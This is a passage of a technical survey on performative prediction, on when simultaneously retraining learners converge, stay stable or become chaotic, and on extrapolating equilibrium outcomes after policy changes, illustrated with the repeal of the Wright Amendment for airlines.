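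The remedy is to fit a model that takes both the features and the recorded prediction as inputs, but the data generally cannot separate their effects if the deployed prediction is a fixed function of the features. Suppose the school has always deployed f = X1, so that average knowledge is 0.6·X1. A model that attributes all of this to the prediction fits perfectly. If the school then stops making predictions, which sets f to 0, this model forecasts 0 for everyone. Its mean squared error is 2, which is higher than the 1.16 of a model that ignores the prediction and still forecasts 0.6·X1.

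Three kinds of deployed model avoid this problem:

- **Randomized predictions.** If the school adds random noise to its predictions, students with the same hours of study receive different ones. Those with a prediction 1 point higher end up knowing 0.4 less on average. The result applies to new models whose predictions lie within the range that the noise covered for similar students.
- **Predictions more complex than the direct effect.** Suppose study affects knowledge in a straight line, but the school deployed f = X1 + 0.5·X1². Knowledge then contains a curved term, −0.2·X1², which can only come from the prediction. Dividing −0.2 by 0.5 gives −0.4.
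- **Predictions in categories.** If the school only labels students "at risk" or "not at risk", outcomes jump at the cutoff while study changes smoothly. The jump measures the effect of the label. To apply this effect far from the cutoff, the learner must assume that the label adds the same amount for everybody.

In simulations with US census income data and 200,000 training records, the model that used recorded predictions matched one trained directly on data from the new deployment under each of these conditions, and even a little noise was enough. With smaller samples, errors grew as the new model differed more from the old one, which is a reason to change a deployed model in small steps. This approach works only if the institution has kept its old predictions.

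The analysis assumes that people do not change their features and that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome. The second assumption is doubtful in the school example if total teaching time is limited. Raising one student's prediction by 1 point moves teaching time to classmates and lowers that student's knowledge by 0.4 points. If a new model raises everybody's prediction by 1 point, the school has no reason to move time, and nobody's knowledge changes. A trial that randomized individual predictions would estimate the first effect correctly, but applying that estimate to the new model would wrongly forecast a 0.4-point loss for every student.

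### Opponents who learn from the trial

Experiments become less informative when the learner faces the same opponent again. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates this with a game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent begins by taking two. If the player also takes two, four stones remain, and the opponent can win by taking one. If the opponent mistakenly takes two, the player takes the last two and wins.

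The player can find out whether the opponent makes this mistake only by trying the strategy, and a success shows the opponent what went wrong. If the opponent corrects its reply, the strategy that just won loses the next game. The paper therefore evaluates a strategy by its value after the opponent has updated. Its real example is the poker program Libratus, which played a 120,000-hand match against professionals and, between sessions, computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

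Insurers and universities may avoid this difficulty when each applicant is new, although applicants can also learn from earlier ones. A firm that tests prices against the same rival for years cannot assume that the rival will keep responding as it did in the tests. In matching pennies, choosing heads or tails with equal probability is safe even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance, but a learner who always plays this way gains no advantage over opponents who do not adapt.

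## What happens when several learners adapt at once?

An opponent who adapts is often another learner that also retrains on recent data. Each time one learner retrains, it changes the data the others train on next. The models may converge, oscillate more and more widely, or keep changing without any pattern. An equilibrium is therefore a useful guide to new conditions only if the learners reach it.

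### Two kinds of equilibrium among learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends performative prediction to n learners. Each learner has its own model, loss and distribution map, which gives the data it will see for every combination of deployed models. Navigation apps, for example, forecast travel times on the same roads, and drivers choose routes based on these forecasts, so all the apps see and influence the same traffic. Universities see different data because each receives its own applications, but applicants tailor these to several universities at once.

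The distribution maps include everything that drivers and applicants do in response. The theory assumes these maps don't change, so it doesn't cover drivers who gradually stop trusting the forecasts.

In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each learner's model is the best fit to the data that the whole combination of models produces. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner could lower its loss by deploying a different model while the others keep theirs, even taking into account how its switch would change the data. Narang and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the slope of a learner's loss, with respect to its own parameters, into two terms:

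- The *fitting term* is the change in loss if the model changes and the data stay the same.
- The *influence term* is the change in loss if the data shift as they would in response to the new model, but the learner's loss is still calculated with the old one.

In a Nash equilibrium the two terms add up to zero for every learner, unless a model is at the edge of its allowed range. In a stable equilibrium the fitting term is zero by itself.

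Suppose two ride-share firms each choose a surcharge. Each firm gets 105 rides, minus 10 for each dollar of its own surcharge, plus 5 for each dollar of its rival's. Its gain is its surcharge times its rides, minus a penalty of 10 times its surcharge squared, which discourages extreme prices.

| | Surcharge | Rides per firm | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | $4.20 | 84 | 176.40 |
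| Nash equilibrium | $3.00 | 90 | 180.00 |
| Highest joint gain | $3.50 | 87.5 | 183.75 |

At $4.20, a firm that takes its 84 rides as given has no reason to change its surcharge, because a small increase would add revenue and penalty at the same rate, 84 per dollar. But the firm overlooks the 10 rides it loses for each extra dollar, which cost it 42. At $3.00, the fitting term alone would favour a higher surcharge by 30 per dollar, but the lost rides cost 30, offsetting that gain.

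Ordinary retraining can lead only to the stable equilibrium, because it ignores the influence term. To find the Nash equilibrium, learners must estimate their own influence. Narang and colleagues propose that each learner add random noise to its decisions and compare the resulting data with data collected without it. If the data respond linearly, and under further conditions that give the game a single Nash equilibrium, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A method that uses only observed losses may need a number of rounds that grows with the square of the number of parameters.

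### The ride-share experiment

Narang and colleagues compare the two equilibria in a simulation based on public data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. They group the rides into $5 price bins and report results for rides of about $10. They use the data to set each firm's usual demand at 11 locations. Two simulated firms then choose how far to raise or lower their prices from the usual price at each location. The researchers assume that a 50 per cent price increase reduces demand by 75 per cent, and that prices at one location do not affect demand at another.

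Efficiency is measured as the firms' total loss in equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss they could achieve together. Revenue counts as negative loss, so a ratio closer to 1 is better. The ratio is 0.899 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 at the stable one. Competing therefore costs the firms about 10 per cent of the best joint result, and retraining without regard to their own influence costs them about another 7 per cent.

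They also simulate firms that ignore some of the effects of prices on demand. If a firm accounts for its own influence but ignores its rival's, both firms earn less than in the Nash equilibrium. If a firm ignores both influences, its better-informed rival earns more than in the Nash equilibrium.

The surcharge example suggests why. A firm that ignores all influence charges $5.25, which sends riders to its rival. If the rival responds as well as it can, its gain is 215 instead of 180, while the first firm's gain falls to 86. The rival would therefore lose if the first firm corrected its mistake.

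The researchers chose the demand response themselves, so the experiment compares equilibria within a model and is not evidence of how Boston riders behave. The loss function also multiplies demand by the change in price rather than the full fare, so it understates what a firm loses when riders leave.

### When simultaneous retraining converges

For a single learner, retraining converges if the ratio of sensitivity times smoothness to strong convexity is below 1. With several learners, each has a ratio rᵢ = sᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, where the sensitivity sᵢ now measures how far learner i's data move when the whole combination of models moves. If each learner's loss depends on the other models only through the data, the condition that Narang and colleagues derive is:

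- ρ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

Exactly one stable equilibrium then exists, and simultaneous retraining converges to it. The argument for a single learner also shows that if two combinations of models are a distance δ apart, learner i's two refitted models are at most rᵢδ apart. The distance between the two refitted combinations is the square root of the sum of the learners' squared distances, so it is at most ρδ. Each round of refitting therefore multiplies the distance to the stable equilibrium by at most ρ. In the surcharge example, each firm's ratio is about 0.56 and ρ is about 0.79, so the firms converge to $4.20.

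The condition becomes harder to meet as learners are added. If every ratio were 0.3, it would hold for at most eleven learners. The ratios may also grow, because each learner's data depend on more models. If the condition fails, there may be no stable equilibrium, or retraining may fail to reach one that exists.

### One more vendor at the school

The school that moves teaching time away from students with high predictions shows how an additional learner can prevent convergence. Suppose n vendors sell predictions to the school, and the school responds to their sum:

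- Y = X1 + e − L × (sum of the predictions)

As before, Y is knowledge, X1 is study, and L is 0.4. If each of n vendors predicts a·X1, the coefficient on study in the resulting data is 1 − nLa. All vendors then refit to this coefficient, so their predictions stop changing only if a = 1/(1 + nL). Each simultaneous refit multiplies the deviation from this value by −nL.

| Vendors | Stable coefficient | Deviation multiplied by | Result of simultaneous refitting |
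|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | −0.4 | converges |
| 2 | 0.556 | −0.8 | converges slowly |
| 3 | 0.455 | −1.2 | diverges |

Suppose two vendors have settled at 0.556 and a third enters with the same coefficient. The next four refits give coefficients of 0.333, 0.6, 0.28 and 0.664. After nine refits the coefficient is negative, so the models predict that students who study more know less. At 0.455 every vendor's error would be as small as the noise e allows, so this point is both stable and a Nash equilibrium. The vendors do not reach it because each refit overshoots it.

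If all three vendors move only half-way to the newly fitted coefficient, the deviation from the stable value is multiplied by −0.1 instead. The coefficients are then 0.444, 0.456 and 0.454, converging to the stable value. With eight vendors, however, even half-way moves diverge. The vendors can also take turns, each refitting to data that already reflect the previous vendor's change. Starting from 0.556, the three vendors choose 0.33, 0.42 and 0.48 in the first round and 0.51, 0.44 and 0.43 in the second. With L = 0.4, taking turns converges for any number of vendors.

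The fitted coefficient is not invariant, because it changes with the number of vendors. L stays the same, as does the condition that every vendor's model fit its own data. Anyone who knew these could predict, without data from any school with two vendors, that a second vendor's arrival would lower the coefficient from 0.714 to 0.556. The same calculation gives 0.455 for three vendors, but this prediction is wrong if they all refit fully at the same time. Whether it is right depends on how far and in what order the vendors adjust their models, which the equilibrium condition does not specify.

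### From stability to chaos

The vendors' coefficients can grow without limit. If the models have to stay within bounds, learners who overshoot may instead keep moving irregularly. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study learners who all predict the same outcome, which falls as a weighted sum of their models rises, as it does at the school. A learner's weight in this sum is its influence. Their motivating example is a market where hedge funds move prices by trading on their price forecasts, and each fund's capital is its influence.

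Each model divides a total weight of 1 among the features. In every round, a learner multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the learner's error with respect to that weight, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The *learning rate* sets the size of these adjustments. If the features vary independently enough, there is exactly one stable combination of models, and it also minimizes the learners' total error.

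Under some technical conditions, the learners converge to this combination if their learning rates are small enough for their given influences. But Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed learning rate the learners share, the process becomes chaotic once their combined influence is large enough, even with only two features. A learning rate that lets a few learners converge can therefore lead to chaos when more join. A single learner with the same total influence would behave in the same way.

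Chaos here means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. To prove this, Piliouras and Yu find a path on which a feature's weight first rises and, two rounds later, is below where it began. Known theorems then imply that the process has cycles of every length and is chaotic. The proof does not show how common the chaotic starting points are.

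Their simulation has two features, the first of which has a weight of 0.7 in the stable model. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to about 0.998, then 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. Their equation implies that, at this learning rate, the stable point stops attracting nearby models when the combined influence exceeds about 8.5. In the simulations, the weight reached 0.7 when the learning rate was small enough. At the higher rate, it still moved irregularly when the learner estimated the slope from samples, and the prediction error was also chaotic.

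In the chaotic case the equilibrium is still unique and has not moved, but it is a poor forecast of the model in most rounds. The learners' update rule is also fixed, so anyone who knew it and the current models exactly could calculate the next ones. But small errors in measuring the current models grow over time, so the rule is of little use for predicting models many rounds ahead. These results come from theory and simulation, so they don't show that real markets have crossed the threshold.

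### Convergence under weaker conditions

A learner usually doesn't know its distribution map, so it may be unable to check the condition on ρ. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace the separate constants for sensitivity and smoothness with one that each learner can estimate as it retrains. This constant measures how much the slope of the learner's loss, at a given combination of models, changes when the deployed models change by one unit. Retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the learners' squared constants is below the strong convexity of the game as a whole. For the finite-sample guarantee, it must be below half the strong convexity.

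In the vendor example, the measure is L√n for each vendor, so the root of the summed squares is nL. If the loss is half the squared error, the strong convexity constant is 1, and the condition becomes nL < 1. Simultaneous refitting starts to fail exactly when nL reaches 1.

If the condition does not hold, the algorithm from Zhong and colleagues adds a penalty on large parameters to every learner's loss, just strong enough to ensure convergence. The penalty makes the equilibrium reachable but also moves it. With three vendors and their penalty setting, the coefficient converges to about 0.27, while the best fit to the resulting data is 0.68. Each vendor's mean squared error is then 1.17. Half-way moves would have reached the original equilibrium, where the error is 1. Anagnostides and colleagues raised the same objection to penalties for a single learner.

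Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated games. In one of them, 28 countries adjust their oil exports. The algorithm converged within 10 rounds in that game, and total revenue at the weakest response they simulated was about $618 billion, compared with $85 billion under ordinary retraining. In their version of the ride-share game, which has a curved demand function, total revenue at the weakest response was 228,348 with the algorithm and 207,515 with ordinary retraining. At the strongest response, the totals were 214,854 and 49,624.

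These revenues are weak evidence that the algorithm finds better equilibria. Oil exporters can raise their total revenue by all holding back supply, even though each would gain by exporting more. A penalty on changes in exports may simply make them hold back.

The title's reference to arbitrary distribution maps is also too broad. The theorem requires a finite limit on how fast the slopes change, and no such limit exists if an outcome jumps at a threshold, as when a hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff.

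### Stable mixtures with many learners

Farina and Perdomo do cover such jumps by extending their result on stable mixtures to any number of learners. Their result applies when every learner runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data for T rounds, and it concerns the mixture that gives equal weight to the combination of models deployed in each round. On average over the data this mixture produces, no learner would have done much better with any single fixed model. The improvement is at most the largest average regret among the learners.

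This result requires bounded losses but holds for any number of learners, however strong their influence. The proof is essentially the one for a single learner, which already lets the data depend on the learner's model in any way, including through rivals' models. The definition resembles a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by committing to one action, but the comparison here keeps the data as they were and so leaves out the influence term.

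Fitting to all past data, which is a no-regret method for suitable losses, also solves the three vendors' problem. If they start with a coefficient of 0.556 and fit to all the data collected since the third vendor arrived, their coefficient moves to 0.333, then 0.467, then 0.458, and converges to 0.455. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, so the vendors make smaller changes. The learners in the chaos theorem, by contrast, never reduce their learning rate.

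In general, however, the theorem guarantees only that the mixture is nearly stable. The models may keep changing, so an outsider who knew the mixture could predict averages over many rounds but not necessarily what the learners will deploy next.

The mixture also specifies which models the learners deploy together. Suppose two navigation apps forecast the probability that a road will be jammed. Drivers take the road if their app's forecast is at most 0.5, and the road jams only if the users of both apps take it. Each app forecasts 0.5 on half the days and 0.51 on the other half.

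| | Road jams on | Each app's mean squared error | Error of the best fixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both apps use 0.5 on the same days | 50% of days | 0.255 | 0.250 |
| Each app picks its days independently | 25% of days | 0.255 | 0.188 |

The apps have almost no reason to retrain in the first case but do in the second, even though each app uses each of the two forecasts just as often in both cases. While the apps are learning, their shared history can create this coordination by itself. After they stop learning, they would need a common signal for which forecast to use each day, and rival firms may not have one.

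## Will agents play the same equilibrium after a change?

Even when agents settle into an equilibrium, their payoffs may not determine which one. The earlier entry game, where a firm earns 1 if it enters alone and each firm loses 1 if both enter, has two equilibria without randomization: only firm A enters, or only firm B does. With a subsidy of 0.5 for each entrant, a lone entrant earns 1.5 and two entrants lose 0.5 each, so the same two equilibria remain. If the firms play one of these, exactly one firm will enter, but the payoffs don't determine which.

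An *equilibrium selection rule* fills this gap by giving the probability of each equilibrium for given payoffs. Suppose firm A was the lone entrant in 70 per cent of markets before the subsidy. If selection works the same way afterwards, A's share stays at 70 per cent. If the subsidy leads both firms to expect that B will enter, A's share falls to zero, even though each firm has the same preferences as before and still responds optimally to its rival. A learner that knows every agent's preferences could therefore still make the wrong prediction.

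### When extrapolation matches the equilibrium prediction

Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, ask when a forecaster can avoid solving the game at all. The forecaster would estimate from past data how behaviour depends on observed characteristics, then apply that relation to the characteristics that agents will have after a policy change. This is plain extrapolation, which economists call a decomposition method. It gives the same average prediction as solving the new game if three conditions hold:

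- **Public change.** The policy changes only a part of payoffs that all agents observe, and this part tells them nothing about each other's private information.
- **Observed range.** The new payoffs lie within the range that the past data cover.
- **Stable selection.** Wherever the set of equilibrium actions at given payoffs is the same before and after the policy, the selection rule at those payoffs is the same too.

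The forecaster usually can't observe everything that affects payoffs. The unobserved factors must then be independent of the characteristics the policy changes, at least among cases with the same other observed characteristics.

For example, suppose some airports charge each entrant a fee of 0.5 and others charge nothing. With the fee, a lone entrant earns 1 and two entrants lose 1 each. Without it, a lone entrant earns 1.5 and two entrants lose 0.5 each. In past data, firm A is the lone entrant in 70 per cent of markets with the fee and 60 per cent without it. If the government abolishes the fee, extrapolation predicts that A will enter 60 per cent of the markets that used to have it.

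This prediction is correct under the three conditions. Once the fee is gone, both firms know they face the payoffs of a market without one, so the equilibria are the same as in markets that never had a fee. Stable selection means firms choose between these equilibria as they did before in markets without a fee, which gives A 60 per cent. The observed-range condition ensures that the data include such markets.

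The selection condition compares behaviour under the same payoffs before and after the policy, not behaviour in the same market. It allows A's share in the affected markets to fall from 70 to 60 per cent, even though markets with and without the fee have the same two equilibria. But it doesn't allow the abolition of the fee to make firms favour B in markets without a fee. If the game has only one equilibrium, the condition always holds.

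### An invariance claim about strategic agents

This is an ordinary invariance claim in which the observed characteristics are an invariant set for the agents' actions. Firms still respond to the policy and to each other, but the data already include firms that responded to the same payoffs. Invariance fails for Lucas's Phillips curve because a regression of output on inflation omits expected inflation, which the policy changes.

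The invariant set has to include every rival's characteristics. If the government abolishes the fee for B alone, A's own payoffs stay the same, but A may enter less often because B is more likely to enter. A predictor based only on A's characteristics would miss this change.

Canen and Song also apply the result to auctions in which the seller changes the reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. If bidders know the reserve price and the auction has a single symmetric equilibrium, the seller can use past auctions with similar reserve prices to predict revenue, without estimating what the goods are worth to bidders. But past reserve prices must not reflect anything about the goods' value that is missing from the data.

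The result does not cover policies that change who plays or what they can do. If two firms merge or a new rival arrives, past data do not show how the new set of firms will behave. Similarly, when a government abolishes a welfare programme, data from people who still had it do not show what its users will do instead. A learner deploying a new model has to check for similar changes. An insurer that has often varied its discount for safe driving can predict the response to another discount in the same range, but not the response to its first offer of monitored driving.

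Extrapolation can also fail if the policy changes private payoffs. Suppose each firm privately knows what it would earn by entering alone, and earns 1 less if its rival enters too. These amounts are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, a firm enters if its amount exceeds about 0.36, which happens 36 per cent of the time. If a policy raises every amount by 1, extrapolating the old rule predicts that each firm will enter 74 per cent of the time.

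But a firm with an amount of 0.5 used to enter only because its rival would probably stay out. Now that the rival enters more often, the threshold rises to about 0.64 and each firm enters 64 per cent of the time. Canen and Song prove that extrapolation overstates entry in this example for any increase in the private amounts. The forecaster could avoid the error with data from markets where firms had already received a publicly known bonus of 1, because those firms would have accounted for their rivals' bonuses.

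### Payoffs outside the observed range

If a policy takes some markets outside the observed range, the forecaster can still calculate bounds on a firm's entry rate. Suppose 80 per cent of markets will have payoffs that appear in the data, and firm A entered 60 per cent of comparable markets in the past. Applying that rate to the 80 per cent gives entry in 48 per cent of all markets. A might enter none or all of the remaining 20 per cent, so its overall entry rate will be between 48 and 68 per cent. Canen and Song show that these bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, because two games can produce the same past data but entry rates at opposite ends of the range after the policy.

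Canen and Song test the bounds in a simulated entry game where each firm has an observed characteristic between −2 and 2, and a policy raises both firms' characteristics by a. The equilibrium prediction stays inside the bounds for every a from 0 to 3, and they conclude that the bounds can remain informative well outside the observed range. But the width of the bounds equals the share of markets that the policy moves outside that range. In their simulated population, the width is about 25 percentage points for a = 1, 71 for a = 2 and 97 for a = 3, so the bounds exclude almost nothing at the largest shift.

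In a second set of simulations, the selection rule changes. In markets with two equilibria, each firm is equally likely to be the entrant before the policy, but firm A is always the entrant afterwards. A's entry rate can then fall outside the bounds, particularly when the policy shift is small. With larger shifts it often falls inside them, but only because the bounds are wider.

When payoffs stay the same, the error in A's predicted entry rate equals the share of markets with two equilibria times the change in A's chance of being selected. In the baseline simulation, that share is about 10 per cent, so raising A's chance from 50 to 100 per cent adds about 5 percentage points to its entry rate, and raising it to 70 per cent adds about 2. The average forecast across many markets can therefore be fairly accurate even when forecasts for particular markets are badly wrong.

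### The repeal of the Wright Amendment

The Wright Amendment, a US law from 1979, limited flights from Dallas Love Field airport to destinations in Texas and some neighbouring states. In *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) used an entry game to predict the effects of repealing it. They made no assumption about which equilibrium the airlines would play, and reported the largest increase in entry that their model allowed for each airline. The full repeal took effect in 2014, so Canen and Song could compare these predictions, and their own extrapolations from the same older data, with actual entry in 2015.

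Their extrapolations use data on 2,742 markets, each a trip between two airports, with or without a connection. They estimate how entry depends on the amendment and on characteristics such as distance, local income and each airline's presence at the airports. They then predict entry in the 81 affected markets with the amendment variable set to zero. One version assumes a linear relation and the other allows a more flexible one. The table also gives the plain difference in entry between unaffected and affected markets before the repeal, calculated from their estimates. All figures are changes in the share of affected markets served, in percentage points.

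| Airline | Linear extrapolation | Flexible extrapolation | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Plain difference | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3.0 | 12.8 | 46.3 | 40 | −4 |
| Delta | −2.3 | 17.4 | 49.9 | 54 | 46 |
| Southwest | 50.8 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 10 | 47.1 |
| United | −0.9 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 28 | 0 |

Both extrapolations work best for Southwest, where they are within 4 points of a very large change. The plain difference would have predicted an increase of only 10 points, because the affected markets differed from the others in ways that made Southwest more likely to serve them. Adjusting for those differences also removed most of the false increase for American and United.

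The linear version captures the negligible entry by American and United. Canen and Song say that the flexible version does too, but it is 17 points too high for American, more than four times its standard error of 3.6 points. The theory favours the flexible version because an entry game does not generally produce a linear relation, but the linear version did better here.

Both versions failed for Delta, by 48 and 29 points. Canen and Song suggest that Delta may have changed in the meantime, notably by acquiring Northwest Airlines. Such a merger changes the set of players, so their theorem would not cover it. They also point out that Delta flew from Love Field only to Atlanta, while the data count each connecting trip through Atlanta as a separate market. Delta's entry into about 37 of the 81 markets may therefore largely reflect one decision. The agreement that led to the repeal also reduced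 the number of gates at Love Field, which the older data could not reflect.

None of the four changes exceeded Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum, but this is a weak test because, for American and Delta, the maximum allows anything from no entry to entry into about half of the markets. That range did little to help predict American's behaviour, but it did include the possibility of large-scale entry by Delta, which the extrapolations missed.

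The test provides only indirect evidence about equilibrium selection. The Southwest forecast could have succeeded because most markets had only one equilibrium, and the Delta forecast could have failed even if the selection rule stayed the same.

### What could change the selection rule

Many applied studies assume a rule that satisfies the selection condition, for example that firms always play the equilibrium most profitable for a particular firm. Canen and Song think the condition is reasonable for small policy changes, such as a 10 per cent increase in market size. But even a small change can alter what firms expect of each other, and in the entry game those expectations determine who enters.

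A published forecast can change which equilibrium agents play without changing any payoffs. Suppose a consultancy finds that firm A entered 70 per cent of past markets and publishes a forecast naming A as the entrant in every new one. If both firms believe it, A's best response is to enter and firm B's is to stay out, so A enters every market. The forecast is always right, but a forecast naming B would have been right too. Both forecasts are performatively stable and optimal. If nobody had published a forecast before, past data could not have revealed how the firms would respond to one.

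Which equilibrium agents play can also depend on history. If the incumbent usually keeps a market, a temporary closure may let its rival take over and remain after the original payoffs return. Learning systems can reach different equilibria depending on their starting models and the order in which they retrain. A forecaster could include the incumbent's identity or the starting models as features, but would need past data in which these varied.

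Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, examine how often equilibrium selection matters when two firms can enter or leave a market over time. Each firm can move only at random moments, so the two never move simultaneously. Blevins and Jeong searched more than 100 million combinations of parameters and usually found a single equilibrium. But several equilibria existed in up to 16 per cent of the cases where the market could not profitably support both firms, firms discounted the future at standard rates, and chances to move were not too rare.

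Cases with several equilibria typically had two stable ones that mirrored each other, each favouring a different firm, and an unstable one that treated the firms alike. Which equilibrium the firms play can therefore greatly affect which firm is active after an entry subsidy. The share of time that both firms are active is the same in the two mirror-image equilibria, so forecasting it does not require knowing which of the two the firms will play.

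Blevins and Jeong also find that an estimation method that assumes a single equilibrium can converge to the unstable equilibrium even when the data came from a stable one. Methods that start from the observed frequencies of firms' choices recover the equilibrium the firms played. This favours staying close to observed behaviour, as extrapolation does, but Canen and Song's theorem covers only static games. They leave dynamic games, where a policy also changes the future payoffs agents expect, to later work.

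### Reporting every equilibrium

A forecaster who doubts that selection is stable can report the whole set of equilibrium outcomes. Ciliberto and Tamer show how to do this when payoffs are also unknown. For any candidate payoffs, the model gives the share of markets where A entering alone is the only equilibrium, say 30 per cent, and the share where either firm could be the lone entrant, say 20 per cent. A must then be the lone entrant in 30 to 50 per cent of markets, whatever the selection rule, even if it differs between markets. These payoffs are possible if A is alone in 40 per cent of markets in the data, but not if it is alone in 60 per cent. The forecaster then makes predictions for all the possible payoffs, as in Kline and Tamer's method.

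How useful this set is depends on the question. In the subsidy example, A could enter anywhere from none to all of the markets, but every market has exactly one entrant. A regulator who only wants to know whether each market will be served therefore gets a definite answer. The number of entrants is not always predictable, however. Ciliberto and Tamer describe markets that could support either one large airline or two small ones.

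Leaving out randomized strategies can also make the set too small, or even empty. Kline and Tamer give an example with three firms in a circle, where each profits from entering only if the next firm stays out. If the first firm enters, the second must be staying out, which means the third enters. But the third profits from entering only if the first stays out. Assuming the first firm stays out leads to a similar contradiction, so there is no equilibrium without randomization. A policy could create this situation even if every past market had such an equilibrium.

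Their method covers changes that extrapolation excludes, such as the arrival of a new firm, but it requires a model of payoffs. Canen and Song object that methods of this kind are complicated and often give ranges too wide to guide policy. The complexity may be less of an obstacle now, since Kline and Tamer ran all the calculations for their own airline application in less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

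A forecaster can narrow the range by limiting how far the selection rule might move. In the example where A is the lone entrant in 30 to 50 per cent of markets, the range shrinks to 38 to 44 per cent if A's chance of being selected in markets with two equilibria is between 40 and 70 per cent. This calculation requires knowing how many markets have two equilibria. Extrapolation does not estimate payoffs, so a forecaster who only extrapolates cannot tell how much the prediction depends on the selection rule.
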